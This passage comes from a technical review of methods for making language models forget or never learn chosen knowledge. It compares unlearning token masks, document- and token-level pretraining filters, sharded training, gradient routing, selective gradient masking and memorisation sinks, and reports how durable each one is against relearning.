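Yüce and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictional authors, and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) on forgetting ten famous people from RWKU. They tuned every method with the same kind of automated search. GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers and agreed with human raters on about 96% of a sample of 440.

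Forgetting is the percentage drop in the ratings of forget answers, and damage is the percentage drop in the ratings of retain answers. Some forget prompts begin with retained questions and answers. JensUn is the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, and SatImp weights tokens by their probability.

| Method | TOFU forgetting | TOFU damage | TOFU net | RWKU forgetting | RWKU damage | RWKU net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
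| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | – | – | – |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| Gentler loss, no mask | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |

ATWU had the best net score on both benchmarks. JensUn came close on TOFU but made the model's ordinary writing highly repetitive. RMU, which has no token mask, did less damage than ATWU on TOFU.

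RWKU is a harder test because the model has to forget paragraphs about people and then answer questions about them. RWKU also has no retain data of its own, so Yüce and colleagues used text about ten other people. With ATWU, the quality of the retained answers still fell by more than a fifth.

ATWU did much worse on small forget sets. When the 8B model had to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, or 40 questions, ATWU's net score was 50.0, compared with 70.6 for DPO. With Llama-3.2-1B, the gap was wider, at 29.5 to 72.2. DPO made the 8B model's ordinary answers worse, but not the 1B model's. Yüce and colleagues attribute ATWU's weakness here to the small number of examples and scorer updates. This matters in practice because a deletion request from one person may contain even less text. The researchers ran each final test only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

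### How much would a perfect mask gain?

ATWU's scores ranked tokens correctly 75% of the time when measured against GPT-4o's labels of the secret words in TOFU, compared with 67–68% for the best of the other masks. The labels are probably a good standard. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) manually checked labels made with the same procedure and found more than 98% correct.

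The next table compares ATWU's scores with the labels, which serve as a perfect mask. The model is Llama-3.2-1B, and the task is to forget 10% of the authors. The figures are net scores.

| Forget loss | No mask | ATWU scores | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 24.8 | 27.2 | 39.5 |
| Gentler loss | 41.5 | 58.5 | 86.2 |
| Gentler loss with the score in the exponent | – | 78.1 | 86.2 |

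With the gentler loss, true labels added 44.7 points and ATWU's scores added 17.0, or 38% of the gain from true labels. Also putting the score in the exponent raised ATWU's share to 82%. Much of ATWU's success therefore comes from how the loss uses the scores rather than from their accuracy. The two bottom entries for true labels are the same because the exponent makes no difference when every score is 0 or 1.

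The perfect mask mainly improved forgetting. Adding it to the gentler loss raised forgetting from 50.0% to 90.2% and reduced damage from 8.5% to 3.9%. The gentler loss already did little damage on its own, so the mask may mainly let training push harder on the secret words before the damage becomes too great.

### Where the separation breaks down

In the three-token example, suppose the retained text often uses "Love" in similar sentences, which raises its conflict to 0.95. If "Love" and "Inspired" now have a joint conflict of 1.05, the pair with the lowest joint conflict becomes "of" and "Inspired", which is still at 1.0. The mask then leaves out "Love", which is half the secret, and suppresses the structural word "of".

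Whether this is an error depends on what the forget and retain sets share. If they share the fact itself, high conflict correctly marks it as something to keep. If they share only a word, the model should forget one use of the word and keep the other. Retain conflict can separate these uses only if the model distinguishes their contexts.

A very flexible model creates the opposite problem, because the definition takes the minimum over all possible parameters, including ones that make an exception for a single sentence. Such a model could stop predicting "of" after "Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre" and keep predicting it everywhere else. The conflict for "of" would then be close to zero, even though the word is structural. Ordinary training may never reach such parameters, so the conflict in practice may depend on the training method as well as the text.

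The budget is also hard to set, because nobody knows the true share of forget-specific tokens in advance. Zhai and colleagues found that secret tokens made up 25.5% to 28.2% of TOFU's forget answers, depending on the size of the forget set. If the true share is 28.2%, a budget of 10% would leave out nearly two thirds of the secret tokens, while with a budget of 40%, at least 29% of the selected tokens would be structural. Some TOFU answers contain no secret, such as one saying no information is available about an author's upcoming books. ATWU can handle these in principle, because its budget applies to the whole forget set rather than to each answer.

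A budget that is too small may do little harm if it covers the right part of each secret. Zhai and colleagues suppressed only the first three tokens of each secret phrase, since the later ones often follow from them. With Llama-2-7B and 5% of the authors to forget, this gave a TOFU forget quality of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for suppressing every token in the answer and 0.11 for suppressing three random tokens. With Llama-2-13B, suppressing the first three tokens gave 0.50 and suppressing the whole phrase gave 0.58. But the recovery theorem doesn't imply that the lowest-conflict tokens come at the start of a phrase. With a small budget, they could be the endings of names whose beginnings the model can still produce.

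The choice of retain set matters even if the budget is right, because R(θ) covers only the text in that set. A word that the model needs elsewhere can have a low conflict because the retain set does not contain it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forget text that explains how to make a bomb by mixing two substances. The word "mix" also appears in harmless questions about cooking, but a retain set without recipes or similar text would do little to protect it.

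Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods without token masks, including versions of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. They wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget data and kept those that the original model could answer. As many as 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers got the lowest rating, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. On more distant topics, the figure reached 98.7%, but Ko and colleagues had trained a model to search for questions that caused failures, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Adding the failed questions to the retain set helped only partly. It could bring back harmful answers, and new failures appeared elsewhere.

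### Whole subjects

Yüce and colleagues did not test ATWU on WMDP or similar data. In TOFU and RWKU, the model has to forget particular people, whose names, dates and works are often easy to distinguish from the surrounding language. In WMDP, the knowledge to be forgotten is spread over many words. Koh and colleagues tried token weights on WMDP, as did Wu and Zhou, but neither group used conflict with the retain data to choose the tokens.

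The mask would probably depend heavily on the retain set. If the retain set were general Wikipedia text, most specialist terms would have low conflict, including harmless ones such as "cell culture", so ATWU could select them and damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. If it were harmless biology papers, the same terms would have high conflict, and the mask might leave out much of the dangerous material, the same problem that Dang and colleagues encountered.

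WMDP's questions would also be an imperfect test of the mask. *SHRED* (2026) finds that many of them depend on knowledge outside the forget texts. Only 46.1% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one long keyword with those texts. In biology, 92.9% did, but many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore keep answering such questions even if the mask selected exactly the right tokens.

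## Can shared text be separated before a model is trained?

The methods described so far start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer can instead remove that material from the text before training, but shared vocabulary makes this difficult too. A list of forbidden words also catches harmless documents, such as a news report about the pandemic's effect on oil prices, and a mostly harmless document may contain a few sentences that teach what the developer wants to keep out.

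### Removing whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and question-answer text. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list checks every document. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set and then confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk. The list has 6,178 terms, and any document containing fewer than two of them stays in the training data.
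2. A classifier checks the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is hazardous. The filter removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105.

A term stayed on the list only if papers from the forget set made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers, so up to 60% could still be in ordinary biology. The list includes "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" and "T4 DNA ligase", all common in harmless laboratory work.

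On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That 44% could be lower in real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, far more than one would expect on the web. It could also be higher, because many of the harmless documents were in the test only because the list had already flagged them. In the main training data, the list flagged 8.42% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed only the flagged documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, which made up 0.94% of all documents. Most of the flagged documents were therefore probably harmless.

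Even the two stages together removed many harmless documents, because the classifier's usual threshold was low. A random sample of the documents removed from the final training stage included the report on oil prices, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

The table gives results in percent. The hazardous-knowledge scores come from WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. For the version with answer options, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the version without options, the model rates each possible answer separately.

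| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous, with options | Hazardous, without options | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

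Filtering by keywords alone removed 9.36% of the documents in the final stage, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. Using both kept MMLU almost unchanged and prevented hazardous knowledge about as well as keywords alone. Most of the rise in the model's general average came from a single reading test, so the rise is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

Without answer options, the filtered models scored close to chance. With options, they scored well above chance, perhaps because some questions contain other clues or because knowing ordinary biology helps rule out wrong answers. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still understand facts they had not learned.

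The filtered models were slow to learn the missing material later. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens from WMDP's forget set, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### Removing single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant parts of each document. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not public health, psychology or non-medical biochemistry.

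The researchers trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so had some medical text, but no more than one-tenth. A document filter must either leave that text in or remove the whole document. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

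Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because the same word can belong to either field. "Virus" may refer to an infection or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford therefore took their labels from the internal features of Gemma 2 9B, an existing language model:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representations into simpler features, gave them about 16,000 features. Language models described each feature and judged whether it was medical, which left 600 after a quality check.
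2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This could capture the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".
4. They used the labels to train a cheaper classifier, which then labelled the full training data. It combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, so it can use the context on both sides of a word.

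The final classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, while ModernBERT, a larger model, scored 0.812. F1 combines the share of medical tokens found with the share of flagged tokens that are medical, and a perfect score is 1.

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of handling the flagged tokens. Suppose the training text is "the nurse will insert the catheter before lunch" and the classifier flags "insert the catheter". Loss masking leaves the sentence intact but does not train the model to predict those three words. They remain in the input, so the model still learns to predict "before" from them. The other method, removal, also replaces each flagged token with the same placeholder, so the model never sees the phrase but loses some of the context for "before". Neither method pushes down the probability of the flagged words, unlike the token masks used after training.

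### Comparing tokens with documents

To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on data with 3% to 50% of all tokens removed. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one that had the same medical loss:

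$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown, measured in training computation, was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both methods were more effective in larger models.

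A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss were proportional to C<sup>−0.05</sup> (an invented exponent), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one 19% higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to be extrapolated. Training computation in this design grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest.

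Measuring loss on medical text may also favour token filtering, since the filter stops the model from training on those tokens. But the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not change scores in other subjects. It reduced the correctness of free-form answers to medical questions by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a figure caption.

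In some of its wrong answers, the model trained with token removal kept the everyday meaning of a word but lost the medical one. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering lets the model distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But in a separate test on models with only 61 million parameters, token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease,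 so this kind of control may not work for separate topics within the removed field.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison between medicine and biology. They also tested document filtering combined with gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, with one ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives results for models of about one billion parameters. Both filters removed 20% of the tokens. The loss columns show how much worse each model predicted correct answers than an unfiltered model did. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring the loss on such text back to the unfiltered model's level.

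| Method | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering did 2.4 times as much damage to medical performance as document filtering, and 2.3 times as much to biology performance. The balance between medical and biology damage was similar for the three smaller model sizes. At these settings, token filtering was stronger but hardly more selective. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's results, because they compared biology at equal medical loss and measured loss on articles rather than answers. A document filter strong enough to match the medical damage might have done more harm to biology.

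Adding gradient ascent gave the most selective result, although gradient ascent often ruins a model when applied after training. Continued training on the retained text may repair much of the collateral damage as it occurs. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, so anyone who has the model's weights and suitable text can still undo the protection with little training.

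### How much do wrong labels matter?

Rathi and Radford tested how label errors affect filtering by randomly switching some labels between medical and non-medical. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

An unlearning mask can suppress a repeated fact even if it misses some mentions, but any mention that a filter misses stays in the training data, where the model can learn from it. A filter with an independent 5% chance of missing each mention has a 99.4% chance of missing at least one of 100. Real errors may be worse than independent ones, because a classifier that misunderstands an expression could miss it every time.

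One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold, which removes more medical tokens but also more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could recover much of the lost general ability from the remaining text, though stronger filtering still made them worse in all areas.

The labels used to train a token classifier do not have to be very precise. When Rathi and Radford gave every token in a sentence or document the same label, classifiers trained on those labels filtered only slightly worse. This is probably because structural tokens such as "the" appear under both labels, which gives the classifier little evidence that they are medical. Token classifiers trained on labels from a much weaker model also became more accurate than those labels, while document classifiers did not.

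All these tests relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones being trained. Rathi and Radford point out that developers of the most capable models will find it harder to get labels from a stronger model.

### What can a model learn from the text that remains?

The classifier looks for tokens about medicine, which are not always the tokens that build medical ability. A plumbing page that explains how pressure changes in a narrowing pipe might help a model reason about arteries, even though it contains no medical words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that such text could pass the filter. They suggest measuring each piece of text by its effect on the model's abilities instead, but did not test this.

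A model can learn something from even very little text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

A model might also infer filtered knowledge from a neighbouring field that stays in the training data. For example, biology papers on how bacteria build their cell walls could help a model infer how some antibiotics work, even if the filter has removed every mention of antibiotics. The near-chance exam scores of Rathi and Radford's models suggest that these models could make few such inferences, but larger models may do better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter.

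With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict the medical words, but it still reads them as context. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to recover as one unlearned with RMU, while a model trained with loss masking needed only three times as many. Removal was therefore about four times as resistant as masking. This fits the idea that the model learns something about the words from reading them.

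Experiments with proteins give more direct evidence that retained data can teach a removed subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models and tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%.

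Some of this gain may come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this filter did not remove. The same could happen in text when fields of knowledge are closely related. The gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data still widened with size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Larger models can therefore learn more from the filtered data while falling further behind models of the same size trained on all of it.

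### Choosing before training

Filtering works best when it begins at the start of training. When Rathi and Radford trained on everything for the first 40% of the run before masking, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they masked from the start. A developer therefore has to decide what to exclude before seeing what the finished model can do. If the filter removes too much or too little, testing a better one means training another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

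This makes filtering a poor way to handle deletion requests, which usually arrive after training. Filtering suits broad subjects that a developer can identify in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Filtering also affects every user of the model, so removing medical text takes that knowledge away from doctors as well as from anyone who might misuse it. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a version trained further on the removed text. This should cost the developer much less than training a second model from scratch, but it would still mean maintaining two models. Routing the forget data to chosen parameters during training is an attempt to provide both versions in a single model.

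## Can forget data be confined to its own part of the model?

If a model learned the forget data in one known group of parameters, a developer could delete that group from the public version and keep the whole model for trusted users. The text that the forget and retain sets share makes this difficult. A medical article on infections also teaches some biology, and every forget text teaches ordinary English. Whoever designs the partition has to decide where the model learns what both sets teach.

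### A separate model for each part of the data

The simplest partition trains several models on different data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train one model on each shard, and pass no information between the models.
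3. Give each model its shard in slices, and save the parameters before adding each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, let the models vote.
5. To delete an example, go back to the parameters saved before its slice, and retrain that one model from there without the example.

This is exact unlearning, because the retrained model could equally have come from training without the example. With S shards and R slices in each, a single deletion is at best S(R + 1)/2 times as fast as retraining everything, or 510 times as fast for 20 shards and 50 slices. Several requests usually affect several shards, so the measured gains were much smaller. With those settings, SISA was 4.63 times as fast for 8 requests on shopping records, 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

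The savings in computation depend on each piece of information being in only one shard. Suppose three documents containing the same address fall into shards 1, 2 and 4 of five. To delete the address, the developer has to retrain three of the five models. If the developer finds only the copy in shard 1, two models can still output the address, and it wins the vote if the other three each give a different answer. Ten copies placed at random would reach about 4.5 of the five shards on average, so deleting them would take almost as much computation as retraining everything.

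Bourtoule and colleagues put each example in one shard because this saves the most time. They also tried grouping examples by how likely their owners were to request deletion, which reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. A developer could put all documents about one person in the same shard, but this wouldn't work for facts that appear throughout the data.

Deleting an example does little harm to knowledge that other examples also contain, since the retrained model learns it again from them. But splitting the data lowers accuracy before anything is deleted, because each model has to learn the common knowledge from its own small shard. On ImageNet, the share of photographs with the right label among the top five guesses fell by about 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the drop to less than one point in a test with ten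 shards, but SISA cannot delete anything the model learned from those images. All these tests used classifiers. If a language model's training data were split into 20 shards, each of the 20 resulting models would have to learn English from a twentieth of the text.

### Choosing which parameters a text can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, partition a single model instead. Every text passes through the whole network, but a mask decides which parts of the network can learn from it. If a layer's output is a and the mask is m, training replaces the output with:

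$$\tilde{a} = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and stop(a) has the same value as a but is treated as a constant in the gradient calculation. If the output is (3, 5) and the mask is (1, 0), the next layer still receives (3, 5), but training on the text can change only the parameters that produce the 3.

For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

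1. Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget texts, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the data. In some runs, only part of the forget set was labelled and the rest was treated as retain data. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge of the forget set than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after the model had retrained on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient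 routing also made the model worse on retain stories, in proportion to the amount of text it routed.

### Absorption

A filter has no effect on a forget text that it misses. Gradient routing can still affect such a text through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that it works as follows:

1. Labelled forget text creates useful features in the reserved part of the model.
2. Those features also help the model predict similar text that has no label.
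3. The model then makes smaller errors on the unlabelled text, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn.

One experiment used a mask to route a single token, "California", to one entry of the representation in a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask had not been applied to them.

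A comparison with DEMix also supports this explanation. DEMix trains one set of subnetworks on forget text and another on retain text, and each text passes through only one set. Unlabelled forget stories therefore never use the forget subnetworks, so the second step of absorption cannot happen. Deleting the forget subnetworks removed the forget knowledge only when every forget story had a label.

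Absorption depends on similarity, so it can also affect harmless text. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 virology-related tokens, including "virus", "DNA", "gene" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons, trained the model on general web text for 32 steps, and let it relearn from two of WMDP's biology documents. The table gives the prediction loss.

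| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| WMDP biology without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion initially hurt the model's performance on general text more than on biology, so the model had come to rely on the reserved neurons for ordinary language. The short repair reversed nearly all of the damage on general text, but performance on biology remained 0.18 worse. The drop on biology was similar without the 20 tokens, which shows that the model had lost more than those words.

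But harmless biology text also contains "gene" and "cell", so the model probably got worse at that too. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't take into account the words around a token, and that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. They suggest only that gradient routing could reduce this harm.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced the training method that Wybitul and colleagues later used to make models more or less entangled. The method reserves some parameters for forget data. Labelled forget text changes only those parameters, and training switches them off for some of the retain text. All other text changes the whole model. This can include forget text that the labels missed, which the method relies on absorption to handle. Shilov and colleagues used the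 method for removal, by deleting the reserved parameters after training.

To apply the mask, Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally, then zero those of parameters outside the part reserved for forget data. Cloud and colleagues instead block the gradient at a layer's output, which also changes the gradients of earlier layers and still lets forget text alter some of the parameters that the model keeps.

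In their first experiment, they tried to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. At every level of missing labels, the method removed more Spanish than filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing did. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, it came close to a model trained on no Spanish. The model's English was slightly worse, about as good as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

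### How much leaks into the rest of the model?

Shilov and colleagues measure how much the kept parameters learn from unlabelled forget text:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

Leakage is the number of forget tokens an ordinary model would need to match the model's loss on forget text after deletion, divided by the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the training data. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. Leakage for a filter is always 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

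Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but the range of sizes is narrow, and English and Spanish are easy to tell apart. Subjects that share most of their vocabulary would probably show more leakage.

Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption directly by switching off the masks and measuring the gradients that each language produced. Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

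### Biology and the subjects next to it

The second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The compute penalty measures the damage as the share of training computation that an unfiltered model could skip and still match the result. On biology, the penalty was 99% for selective gradient masking and 95–96% for the filters. The table gives the penalty for knowledge the model was meant to keep.

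| Method | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one. The filtered models trained for just as long, so they saw more general text in place of the removed articles.

The 38% penalty is probably the clearest measure of what happens to knowledge shared by the forget and retain sets. Medical articles also explain biology, and absorption can draw some of that knowledge into the reserved parameters, which the developer then deletes. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it would therefore also remove shared knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues also suspect that absorption caused closely related subjects to drift away from the rest of Wikipedia in their models.

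Shilov and colleagues prefer their method because, at any given loss on the related subjects, it left the model worse at biology than either filter did. A developer who mainly wants a good medical model could still choose the weak filter and accept that it leaves more biology knowledge in the model.

The removal was about as durable as filtering. Further training on biology restored the original performance after 50 steps in a model unlearned with RMU, 325 with the weak filter, and 350 with either the strict filter or selective gradient masking. Selective gradient masking had almost no advantage over a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, because their models were too small to give useful results on tests such as WMDP.

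The version for trusted users was less successful. Before deletion, the model should have known biology well, but its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. Biology articles could change only the reserved parameters, which were few. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more parameters and let biology articles also change the embeddings and some other layers, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. The shared parameters made biology easier to learn, but some of it stayed in them after deletion. The penalty was then 88%, so this model kept more biology than the one with strict masks.

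### Separating repeated text from general language

The methods so far try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) instead aims to remove the model's word-for-word memory of repeated texts while keeping what the model learned about language from them.

They first tried masks similar to Cloud and colleagues', in which repeated stories changed only the memorising neurons and other stories changed only the general neurons. This worked badly for two reasons. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the whole model worse. The general neurons also adapted to the presence of the memorising neurons, so deleting the memorising neurons did more damage as training went on. Selective gradient masking addresses this second problem by switching off the reserved parameters for some of the retain text.

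Ghosal and colleagues' own method lets all texts train a common set of neurons:

1. In each layer, share 70% of the neurons in the feed-forward part among all texts, and set aside the other 30% as memorisation sinks.
2. Give each text an ID, and use it to choose which 30% of the sinks are active for that text. Every repetition of the text activates the same sinks.
3. Train normally, updating all the active neurons.
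4. Delete all the sinks after training.

The shared neurons could memorise the repeated texts as well. Ghosal and colleagues argue that they mostly don't, because training on other texts keeps erasing what they have memorised. The sinks are inactive for most other texts, so they forget less. A simplified version of their analysis gives the strength of the memory in each group:

$$M_{\text{shared}} = gk - dn, \qquad M_{\text{sink}} = gk - p\,dn$$

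Here k is the number of repetitions, n is the number of other texts, g is the gain from each repetition, and d is the loss from each other text that activates the neuron. A sink is active for a fraction p of the other texts. Suppose a text appears 100 times among 20,000 others, with g = 1, d = 0.005 and p = 0.3. The memory in the shared neurons is then 100 − 100 = 0, and the memory in the sinks is 100 − 30 = 70.

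The proof assumes that no other text has the same next token as the memorised text. This is often false for real text, especially with structural tokens. Many texts continue "in the genre" with "of", so they strengthen that prediction in the shared neurons instead of erasing it. This helps the method, because the model can still produce the phrase after the sinks are removed.

A secret that appears in many differently worded documents could survive in the same way. Each document has its own ID and activates different sinks, but the shared neurons are trained on all the documents. Memorisation sinks are therefore better suited to removing a particular wording than a fact.

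Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on a model of 344 million parameters, with 100 stories repeated 128 times each. Ordinary training brought the loss on those stories close to zero. Deleting the sinks raised the loss to about 66% of its value in a model that had not memorised the stories. On new stories, the model did about as well as one trained normally, and better than one that never saw the repeated stories.

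Ghosal and colleagues also trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on web text, with some repeated stories added. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Much of the memorised text may therefore remain, and the researchers have not yet tested whether an attacker could extract it.

The method also depends on repetitions of a document getting the same ID. It tolerated wrong IDs for 10% of repetitions but worked much less well at 50%. In the larger tests, the ID was a hash of the document's tokens, so a copy with one changed word would normally get a different ID. Near-copies are common on the web and share almost all their n-grams, but this system would treat them as unrelated texts.

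### Several subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends gradient routing to several removable subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to a main network. A virology paper, for example, passes through both the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module and updates the main network with a set probability.

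That probability controls how much the main network learns from virology papers. At zero, it learns nothing from them, not even their ordinary English. At higher probabilities, it learns more of what the papers have in common with other text, but also more virology. Roland and colleagues used 0.5 for a model of 800 million parameters, which had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They also activated a random module for a fifth of the general training batches, so that the main network would work with or without the modules.

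GRAM removed and kept these subjects as well as separately filtered models did, and it removed the subjects far better than filtering when some labels were missing. Its results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run produced all five versions of the 800-million-parameter model, while filtering would have needed five runs.

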